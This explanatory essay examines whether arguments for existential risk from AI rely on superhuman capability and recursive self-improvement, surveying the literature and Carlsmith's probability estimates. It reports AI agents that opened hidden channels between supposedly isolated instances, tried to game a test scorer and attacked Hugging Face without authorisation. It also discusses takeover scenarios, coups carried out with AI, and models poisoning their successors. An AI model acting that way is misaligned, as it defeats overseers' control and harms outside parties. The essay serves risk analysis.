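# Do Arguments for Existential Risk from AI Depend on Superhuman Capability and Recursive Self-Improvement?

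## What superhuman capability and recursive self-improvement mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or of its control over its own future. People who take this possibility seriously have often argued that AI will become far more capable than any human, and that it will do so by improving itself, perhaps too quickly for anyone to react. This argument is decades older than any system that could test it. It has since become a practical matter because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), and those companies are trying to automate AI research.

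The terms "superhuman capability" and "recursive self-improvement" are both ambiguous. A chess program is superhuman at chess, but nobody fears it for that. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define it differently.

### Where the idea comes from

The usual starting point is a paragraph by the mathematician I. J. Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that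 man need ever make".

Popular quotations often stop there, as the one in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does. But Good's full sentence adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The Decoder's copy of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, includes this condition. Good was hopeful on the whole. He thought human survival depended on building the machine early, and that somebody would more likely than not build it within the twentieth century. Vinge complained that Good had left out the disturbing part, which is that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

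According to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Turing wrote before Good, in 1951, that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Good himself described the intelligence explosion in 1959, six years before he named it.

In Good's version, a machine that is already superhuman sets off the self-improvement by designing its successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that became MIRI, reversed the order. His default scenario in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) was a single "seed" AI, a program that people design to improve itself and that becomes superintelligent by doing so. According to LessWrong's short definition, *Seed AI*, such a program might start out with very little intelligence. Anyone who wants to remove one of the two premises from the argument therefore has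 to know which version it uses.

Yudkowsky used the term "recursive self-enhancement" in his 2001 text. The origin of the now standard phrase, recursive self-improvement or RSI, is uncertain, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008 with making it popular and think it plausible that he coined it. His boldest statement of the idea is in a December 2008 post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*. He argued that a process good at developing other processes, if turned on itself, should either flatline or go "FOOM", his word for a runaway. He thought steady progress at a human pace was the least likely outcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a much wider readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom compared humanity's position after an intelligence explosion to that of gorillas,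 whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas, and asked whether anyone could arrange the starting conditions of such an explosion so that humanity would survive it.

### How companies make and run a model

None of these writers had today's systems in mind, and what "improving itself" could involve for those systems depends on how they are made. The leading systems are built on large language models. Programmers create such a model by training a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), rather than by writing out what the model can do.

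In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because these all help with prediction.

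The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The variety behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics uses problems whose answers a computer can check. As Salvaggio (2026) describes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the model writes its way towards an answer, and if the answer is right, training makes that kind of writing more likely. Because the model in effect learns from its own attempts, developers no longer need a human demonstration for every skill. The method works much less well when checking an answer means growing cells in a laboratory.

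Running a trained model is called inference. Inference also uses chips, but a company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow.

All this use of chips is called compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on the standard measure of prediction error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company that triples its training compute and doubles its efficiency has six times the effective compute. To measure how much capability improves as effective compute grows, researchers often combine many benchmarks (standardised tests) into a single score, called a capabilities index. The best known is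 the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI.

Experimental compute is the computing power a developer uses to try out ideas, as opposed to training or running the model it releases. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it made up 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the other 10% going to final training runs. Even an AI with a thousand brilliant ideas would still need chips to find out which of them work.

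### Better than whom, at what, and in what way

"Superhuman" can mean better than a typical person, which is a low standard. Most people cannot program, so a model that writes mediocre code already meets it. For an argument about catastrophe, a more useful standard is better than the best human experts, which is the one I. J. Good used.

People often use "superhuman" for something in between. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make that code run as fast as possible. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Mythos Preview reached a speed-up of about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times. Anthropic calls this superhuman, but the comparison is with a skilled researcher's working day, not with what the best specialist in the world could do in a month. Anthropic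 also warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

A system can be superhuman without being broad. A good chess program beats every human player, so it fully meets the first test, but it can do nothing else. Programs have proved mathematical theorems since 1956, but the early ones were not superhuman, because they proved results that people had already established. A prover that settled questions on which the best mathematicians had failed would be superhuman, though still narrow, and a separate program could check its formal proofs line by line. Chan and colleagues expect that AI could well become superhuman in fields like mathematics and hacking long before it does so generally.

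Skill at mathematics or programming helps with AI research, but skill at chess does not. In their model, Cunningham and colleagues separate the capabilities that help to find better algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and they show that the first kind could accelerate while the second lagged behind. An AI counts as a superintelligence only if it far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

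An AI company might run a million copies of a competent AI software engineer, none of them better than a good human engineer at anything. A million is, if anything, a low figure. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do what would be a day's work for a human researcher. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems do. By comparison, leading AI companies employ researchers in the thousands.

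Whether a crowd of AI copies is superhuman depends on the task. It clearly outperforms any human team on work that can be divided into pieces, such as finding every security hole in a large body of software. But it may never solve a problem that needs one insight that no copy can have. Chan and colleagues concede that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, and some problems have steps that must be done in sequence, however many workers are available. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore suggests calling growth in the amount of AI work a "labour explosion", since it doesn't require any AI system to become more intelligent.

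The distinction between more and better is not always clear. A chess program plays stronger moves largely because it examines more positions per second. Efficiency improvements in AI can likewise increase either quantity or quality. If inference takes less compute, the same chips can run more copies of a model, and if training takes less compute, the same chips can produce a more capable model.

### Four claims under one name

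"Recursive self-improvement" also has several meanings, and confusing them causes more trouble because they sound like stages of one process. Ord uses the term broadly, for anything from people doing nearly all the work with a little help from AI to AI doing everything, and whether the gains explode or fizzle out. Anthropic reserves it for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". The "self" is loosely defined too, since Ord counts both an AI that edits its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system, which is much closer to what companies do.

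On the inclusive reading the claim is only that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. This is already true. More than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026 came from Claude. People were still choosing the problems and deciding which results to trust, so the stronger claim, that AI does all of the research, was false at the same company in the same month. (Research can also be automatable before anyone automates it. As Cunningham and colleagues note, slow adoption or regulation might keep people in jobs that AI could do.)

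AI progress can slow toward a halt even if AI does all of the research. Suppose a company has no human researchers and a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. The first doubling takes six months. Because the easy ideas get used up, each later doubling needs four times as much work as the one before, with only twice as many researchers to do it. The second doubling therefore takes a year, and the third takes two.

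If each doubling needs only 1.9 times the work of the one before, the doublings take 6 months, then 5.7, then 5.4, with no new chips and no people. This is called self-sustaining acceleration, because progress keeps speeding up although nothing from outside is growing. The break-even point in this example is a factor of exactly two. Economists measure the same thing with the returns to research effort, written r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. The company that stalls has an r of one half, and the one that accelerates has an r slightly above 1. When Good wrote "unquestionably," he left out the condition that r must be above 1, which is why his inference has drawn so many objections.

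Progress can accelerate without ending in an explosion. The second company takes four years to complete its first ten doublings, and by then a doubling takes 3.6 months. If good ideas ran out at that point, progress would have sped up by about two-thirds and then stopped.

Researchers define an explosion in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. This is mathematically possible. If the doubling times in the example kept shrinking by 5% forever, they would add up to ten years, so efficiency would pass every finite level before the ten years were up. Chan and colleagues, writing in the same month, define it much more weakly, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. In a case from Ord, capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next, and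 so on. By the tenth month it is doubling monthly, so it would soon meet Chan and colleagues' definition, but it would never meet Cunningham and colleagues' because it stays finite at every date.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. "Finite-time singularity" is a clearer name for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, and using it leaves "intelligence explosion" to mean the compression of years of progress into months. Chan and colleagues are mainly concerned with a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, on roughly the chips that already exist. This kind could be the fastest, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chip factories take years to build. An older term, "takeoff", means the whole transition from roughly human-level AI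 to AI far beyond that level, and "fast" or "slow" describes how long the transition takes.

Ord observes that rapid progress can be dangerous even without an explosion in the mathematical sense. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old human rate, with many of the same dangers.

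## The existential risk argument and whether it needs superhuman AI

Arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe differ in detail, but most of them use some form of the same six premises:

1. People will build AI systems that are very good at work that brings power, such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems will be agents, meaning that they make plans to reach goals and carry the plans out.
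3. Some of those goals will conflict with what people want, because developers cannot reliably give an AI the goals they intend.
4. Agents with such goals will try to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any goal.
5. They will succeed, to the point where humanity permanently loses control over its future.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Under premise 1, AI has the means to cause a catastrophe. Premises 2 and 3 make it an opponent, since a powerful AI with no goals of its own would be a dangerous tool, like a weapon. Premise 4 explains why the damage would keep growing, because an agent that wanted power would work against the people trying to stop it. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, as Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Premise 6 is a value judgement, and someone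 who expected AI to create a splendid future without us could reject it.

Premise 1 concerns an absolute level of skill, while premise 5 concerns a contest. In a contest, the AI's skill matters only relative to people's defenses, which may include other AI. An argument can therefore work without superhuman AI if something else, such as numbers or access, compensates for the AI's lower skill in premise 5.

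### How capable the AI has to be

The most demanding version of the argument, which *Against the singularity hypothesis* by Thorstad attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, rests on three claims: that self-improving AI will quickly become superintelligent, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis), and that agents with very different goals will nearly all find power useful (the instrumental convergence thesis). This version fails if AI stops at roughly human level. Thorstad reports that most people who expect such rapid growth in intelligence picture a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Bostrom thought that superintelligence would most likely emerge either over minutes to days or over months to years, and that a single project would probably pull far enough ahead to dominate the world.

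*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses a much lower threshold for "superhuman", which there means only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Grace outlines the basic case to identify its gaps. In her outline, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, a future shaped by those goals will probably be about as bad as an empty universe, and a realistic number of such systems could take control of the future from humans. They might do this quickly, through extraordinary intelligence or through destructive ideas only slightly beyond human reach, or slowly, if greater intelligence kept winning them more than their share of money and influence.

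Carlsmith, who was then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, assumes even less capability. The systems he describes need to outperform the best humans only at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as research, engineering, political strategy, hacking or manipulation. They must also make plans and understand roughly what they would gain by having power over people. Many smaller systems working together can count as one. Carlsmith says explicitly that this doesn't require AI to match humans at everything, let alone be superintelligent. In this report's terms, narrow superhuman capability is enough if it is in the right domain.

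Carlsmith also put a probability on each premise, for the period up to 2070:

| Premise | Probability, if the earlier ones hold | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a bearable cost | 65% | Progress may take longer |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Many tasks may not need agents that plan |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove most power-seeking |
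| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may already have prompted a response |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | $1 trillion of damage is a long way from total defeat |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | AI might create a good future anyway |

The product of these probabilities is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the total to more than 10%, and he stressed that it was unstable, ranging from about 1% to about 40% with low and high guesses for each premise. Only the first row is about capability alone. Setting it to 100% raises the original total to about 8%, so most of the doubt in that estimate comes from the other rows, above all how hard it is to make AI safe and who would win. But those two answers also depend partly on capability. Carlsmith admits that his threshold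 includes some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers, and with a superintelligence the probability in the fifth row would be much higher than 40%.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "extremely powerful" they mean having whatever capabilities it takes to threaten humanity's survival. This definition rules out the objection that such an AI would be too weak, but it doesn't specify how much capability is needed. They think systems of roughly human-level intelligence could be enough.

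The argument fails if any one of four things happens. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming powerful enough, the world could ban research into such AI, powerful AI could have goals that leave humanity alone, or people could reliably detect and disable systems with goals that don't. If each had a 50% chance of happening when the earlier ones had not, the risk would be one in sixteen, or about 6%.

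They also define "existential" unusually. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI holds political control but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Carlsmith would probably count that world if people had not chosen it and could not undo it. The difference matters for the slower routes to disaster, where losing political control but keeping private freedom is one of the likelier outcomes.

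### Many copies acting together

Suppose no AI ever outperforms the best humans in nearly all domains. Thorstad, who thinks runaway growth in machine intelligence is improbable, welcomes arguments for existential risk that don't rely on it, but warns that they raise new difficulties. If AI improves more slowly, rivals have time to compete for power and humanity has time to react. If the danger is further off, the case for acting today is weaker. And if AI is less powerful, proponents have to show how it could cause an existential catastrophe and not merely a terrible one. For comparison, Thorstad notes that researchers increasingly agree that even using every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of existential catastrophe.

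The most obvious way AI could pose an existential risk without superhuman intelligence is through large numbers of AIs. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Chan and colleagues give a lower figure of 20 million for OpenAI. Cappelen and colleagues borrow the word "supernumerosity" for this, and imagine millions of human-level AIs in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems. In their scenario, competition between these AIs and humans could end in destruction even if no single AI were more intelligent than a person.

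The answer depends on quantities that nobody has measured well. Grace points out that AI systems with a combined capability slightly greater than that of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the last century, probably could not take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. The answer also depends on how much of the systems' work serves their own goals. Most of the 20 million would presumably be doing what the company had asked. Carlsmith adds that beating the best individual workers is not the same as beating the best human organisations, equipped with the best technology and with AI on their side. However, copies of one system may share information and coordinate far better than people do.

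Some evidence about that last point arrived in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks, and each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others. Two investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another, and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

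Many of these agents faced tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though their written reasoning showed they recognised it was outside their task.

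None of the agents was superhuman in general, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they divided up the work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts to others. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances of passing but would tell the rest something useful. A lone agent could not have run some of these experiments without wrecking its only attempt. METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone.

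However, the comparison is with a lone agent, not a team of skilled human hackers. The group also wasted a lot of effort. Agents duplicated one another's work, and their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. They never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. They worked out within hours how to produce the correct answers, but spent days trying to get around a second check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on. Activity dropped sharply once many of the agents' runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off their access soon afterwards.

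So the incident supports the claim that numbers can partly make up for individual ability, and it is a small case of agents seeking unauthorised access to serve an unrelated goal. It is very weak evidence that such a group could defeat humanity, since one company stopped this one by closing off its access. If a much larger and more capable population of agents did win, the outcome would be existential and not just catastrophic. Survivors of a nuclear war can rebuild, but people who lost to these agents would still face opponents working to keep what they had taken.

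### Narrow skills, slow losses and coups

An AI could be superhuman at one dangerous skill, such as hacking, and ordinary at everything else. If it could break into most computer systems, it could reach money, chips and automated factories. But as Carlsmith notes, the threat depends on how its skill compares with the defences of its day, and defenders will have AI too. An AI with exceptional skill in biology might design a pathogen, which would not infect the AI, but a person or machine would still have to make it in a laboratory. An AI could also gain power through persuasion. Grace imagines AI systems that own nothing and cannot vote but speak so movingly that there is a constant risk of people handing them power.

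A narrow skill can be dangerous even if the AI has no bad goals of its own. Cappelen and colleagues consider misuse by terrorists one of the two most salient ways very powerful AI could end humanity; the other is an AI that nobody controls. In an argument based on misuse, human malice takes the place of premises 2 to 4.

By Thorstad's nuclear yardstick, most of these cases are catastrophic but not existential. Cappelen and colleagues use "catastrophe" for the death of millions or more, and a pandemic or a collapse of power grids could easily kill that many. Humanity would recover from nearly all such events. A narrow skill becomes an existential threat if it produces something that kills almost everyone, or if an agent acts after the initial disaster to prevent recovery, which takes much more than one skill.

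People could also lose control without anybody attacking them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the bargaining power that came with being necessary, and their votes and purchases may count for less too. This could happen without AI surpassing the best humans, as long as it is good enough and cheaper in most jobs. That is still a demanding condition, because it covers nearly all the work on which people's influence depends. No AI has to seek power either, so this could happen even if premises 3 and 4 are false.

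Grace raises an objection to the idea that AI will slowly grow rich. AI systems generally don't receive wages, and the money they earn goes to their owners, so the systems may never accumulate anything. This is a good objection to her own outline, in which the AI gathers resources for itself, but it is much weaker against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If all the income from work went to the owners of AI, most people would still have lost their leverage. Whether that loss is existential depends on whether it is permanent and on the definition used. A population living comfortably under institutions it can no longer influence has lost control of its future, but it might not meet Cappelen and colleagues' test of lost autonomy.

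Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different slow route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which lesser harms from AI, such as manipulated public debate, insecure software and concentrated economic power, weaken political and economic systems until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Of all the routes, this one requires the least capable AI, since systems not much better than today's could be enough. It also has the weakest link to extinction or permanent loss. Societies have collapsed before and others have replaced them, so the argument is incomplete without an explanation of why this collapse would be global and why nobody could rebuild. Carlsmith suggests one way accumulated damage could lead to something worse. An AI that behaves well because it would lose an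 open struggle might change course once other systems had thrown civilisation into disorder.

The last route is people using AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers who obey and officials who turn up for work. An AI workforce loyal to one leader would remove that need, and its builders could also give it secret loyalties. They wrote about AI that is more broadly capable than humans, and one of the dangers they describe is that a few people might have sole access to superhuman skill in strategy, weapons design or hacking. But the point about loyalty doesn't depend on superhuman skill, because robot soldiers and AI officials could replace human ones if they were only as good as the average human in those jobs.

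Carlsmith leaves such cases out of his estimate because the AI in them does what the people controlling it want. A coup in one country would be a catastrophe for its people but perhaps not an existential one for humanity. It would become existential if the regime spread across the world and could never be removed, which AI might make easier, since AI police do not age or change sides. Even then, as Carlsmith notes, it is unclear whether humanity's potential would count as lost, because a permanent dictator could still choose to create a wonderful future. Most people would want to say that it was lost if the dictator was able to create that future but had no inclination to.

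### From capability to power

Many of Grace's objections concern the step from being good at something to having power. She compares a genius in the Stone Age with an average person in twenty-first-century America. The genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the average person can order drinks from across the oceans. Humans are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations, so an AI as clever as a human probably wouldn't gain much from its cleverness alone.

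Grace accepts the obvious reply that AI, trained on an enormous stock of human writing, does not start in the Stone Age, and guesses that AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating with one another. The remaining objection is that an AI slightly smarter than any person is not necessarily smarter than a society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann working on it. Grace notes in a footnote that mathematics can be an exception. If nobody can solve a certain problem, the first AI that can has overtaken all of humanity at that problem, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. But a takeover would be more like running weapons programmes and factories, where a slight advantage over the best individual is not enough to outdo a society.

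Power also depends on what other people allow. Money, legal rights, allies and a good reputation all help, and AI systems may have none of them. Grace expects employers to be wary of systems whose motives they cannot check, and to prefer people with good AI tools wherever the difference in performance is small. Such tools also make people harder to outperform. In her example, an AI agent that makes art would be far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022 who uses AI art programs.

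Carlsmith's best answer is a thought experiment about genetically engineered chimpanzees that are much cleverer than people. Scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment, and the chimpanzees produce vaccine designs, cancer cures and winning military strategies. Carlsmith thinks people would give them influence, despite knowing they might seize power, because a pandemic would be raging or a rival country would be about to do the same. Distrust would hold some people back, but they might then lose elections, customers or wars to those who went ahead. The answer is persuasive only where the AI is much better than the alternatives. Grace's point about humans with good tools matters so much because people would have little reason to take the risk if those humans could do nearly as well as the AI.

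Grace doubts that intelligence is such a decisive advantage. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. Americans with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average IQ, which is far from domination, and Mensa "isn't a major force in the world". Some tasks also leave little room to do better than people already do. No machine can beat a competent human at noughts and crosses, and AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because the weather is chaotic.

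These comparisons are weaker than they look when applied to many copies of an AI, because a person with an IQ of 130 has only one career and cannot become a million people who agree on a plan. A struggle for power is also a competitive task, in which success depends on being better than the opponent. Grace concedes that such tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, although she also expects new methods of defence to counter new methods of attack. If both sides have AI, the contest might settle into a balance much like today's.

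She also objects that taking over the world is hardly ever a sensible way to get what one wants. She would like a good romance, and taking over the universe would in principle help, but it would take an absurd amount of effort. Most AI goals may be similar. An AI trying to raise a retailer's market share, for example, might do best by selling things. The reply is that taking over could be much easier for an AI, and that agents can seek smaller amounts of power when these are easy to get. In July 2026 hundreds of agents attacked an outside company for the sake of a test score. Attacking humanity would be far more extreme, but before the incident one might also have said that breaking into a company would take an absurd amount of effort just to pass a test.

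Finally, Grace suggests that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to corporations. They pursue revenue in ways that conflict with human welfare and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end the world. A defender can answer that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or quit. Grace replies that the argument should then include this premise explicitly. Carlsmith does include it, though only in a footnote, observing that human abilities limit corporations and human values guide them in ways that would not hold for a corporation made up entirely of AI. If this answer is right, replacing people inside organisations with AI is itself dangerous, as Kulveit and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues argue.

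Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a broader challenge to the step from capability to power in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it a transformative technology, but they argue that how fast it transforms society will be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by progress in capabilities. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. They criticise AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics for assuming that superintelligence would remove such obstacles. Two of them had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI belongs in the same category as electricity and the internet.

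This argument is convincing for effects that need society's cooperation, such as a hospital adopting a new treatment or a ministry letting an AI run its payments. But an attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt anything. The agents in the July incident had no permission to talk to one another or to enter Hugging Face's systems, and institutional caution did not slow them down. Physical obstacles would still slow a hostile AI, which would need factories costing billions of dollars to make its own chips. So the view of Kapoor and colleagues counts heavily against a quick takeover that depends on new technology, but much less against hacking, manipulation or the misuse of existing weapons. It mostly suggests that gradual disempowerment would take longer.

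Slow institutions are also slow to mount a defence. Carlsmith's example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, but the problem is still getting worse. Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of institutions, and they regard society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They differ from Carlsmith mainly over how much time there is and how much depends on controlling the AI itself.

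Accidents could make institutions act faster. In 2021 Carlsmith listed early misbehaviour that ought to alarm everyone, including breaking out of contained environments, getting unauthorised access to resources and manipulating the channels through which a system receives its rewards. The agents of July 2026 did the first two and tried hard to do the third. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last. Carlsmith had argued that warnings might stop because a more capable AI is better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, so it may avoid that misbehaviour while its goals stay the same.

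## Whether the argument needs self-improving AI

None of the six premises behind the usual argument mentions self-improvement. They require AI that is good at gaining power, whoever or whatever built it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, says that self-improvement adds substantially to the probability of disaster in most accounts of the danger, but is "not a necessary condition for doom". Both can be true because self-improvement makes several of the premises more likely at once, but most of its effects could also come about in other ways.

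### What self-improvement contributes

Self-improvement's most obvious contribution to the argument is a route to superhuman AI. Human researchers are another route, and they built every AI system up to the early 2020s with hardly any help from AI. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, list several ways a disaster could begin. Researchers might find a better kind of long-term memory for AI. Progress might stall for a decade until somebody discovers a new algorithm. Or small gains might add up, without any breakthrough, until AI systems acting together could push people aside. However, Chan and colleagues note that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for AI that is already superhuman, so a true superintelligence might take much longer to build without AI's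 help.

Self-improvement also leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes. If AI progress ran at ten times today's pace, then by the end of a six-month safety test the newest models would be ahead of the tested one by five years of progress at today's pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a century of technological progress in a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions arriving in quick succession. Defences may speed up too, but more in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in hacking, where both are largely digital. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Time can also run short without self-improvement, for example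 if human researchers make an unexpected breakthrough or a government wastes the years it has. More time may not reveal an AI's faults if the AI hides them well.

A faster pace also widens the gap between the leader and everyone else. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four months. If progress sped up tenfold for everybody, a rival four months behind on the calendar would be 40 months behind in capability, measured at today's pace. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack early to prevent that. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* that a big lead can appear without such a speedup, since AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap, and ChatGPT both had almost no rivals when they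 were released. They add that a small difference can matter enormously, as when a nuclear chain reaction dies out at 0.98 neutrons per neutron but explodes at 1.02. But ChatGPT's lead brought OpenAI customers without giving it control over its competitors, who had similar products within about a year. Self-improvement makes it much easier to explain how a lead could last long enough to matter.

Another risk is that people will understand AI systems less well. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they lose both the chance to spot problems and the expertise to fix them. AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with people supervising only in broad terms in March 2026, and 26% by August. People already understood these systems poorly, because training sets billions of weights that nobody wrote, but until recently people at least designed the training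 and read the code.

The hardest contribution to replace is the passing of flaws from one generation of models to the next. A model with unintended goals could "poison" the development of its successors, as Chan and colleagues put it, perhaps by tampering with their training data. Human developers can also pass on flaws, by reusing a faulty method or training a new model on text that an old one wrote, but they would do so by mistake and would usually stop when they found out.

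These last two dangers don't depend on acceleration, so they would remain even if runaway growth were impossible. If a company hands all its research to AI and progress then slows down, its staff may still have no idea how its models work, and a bad model may still be shaping the next one.

### How much risk remains without it

A little probability theory makes the relationship exact. Let R be an intelligence explosion and C an existential catastrophe. The total probability of catastrophe is

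P(C) = P(R) × P(C|R) + (1 − P(R)) × P(C|not R)

where P(C|R) is the probability of catastrophe if there is an explosion, and P(C|not R) the probability if there isn't. To take invented values, suppose an explosion has a probability of 0.4, and catastrophe has a probability of 0.2 with an explosion and 0.05 without one. The total is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.11.

Now suppose a critic proves that an intelligence explosion cannot happen. P(R) becomes zero and the total falls to 0.05. That cuts the risk by more than half, but a 5% chance of losing everything is still alarming. R raises the risk whenever P(C|R) is greater than P(C|not R), but it is necessary for catastrophe only if P(C|not R) is zero, which almost nobody has argued.

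The remaining risk also depends on how the critic rules out recursive self-improvement. If the critic proves that AI will never do original research, then AI will probably also be worse at strategy and weapons design than people had feared, and P(C|not R) might drop to about 0.01. If the critic proves only that the returns to research effort are too low for the loop to sustain itself, AI might still overtake the best human experts some years later, and the 0.05 would hardly change. Someone who objects to "self-improvement" without saying which step fails therefore hasn't established how much risk remains.

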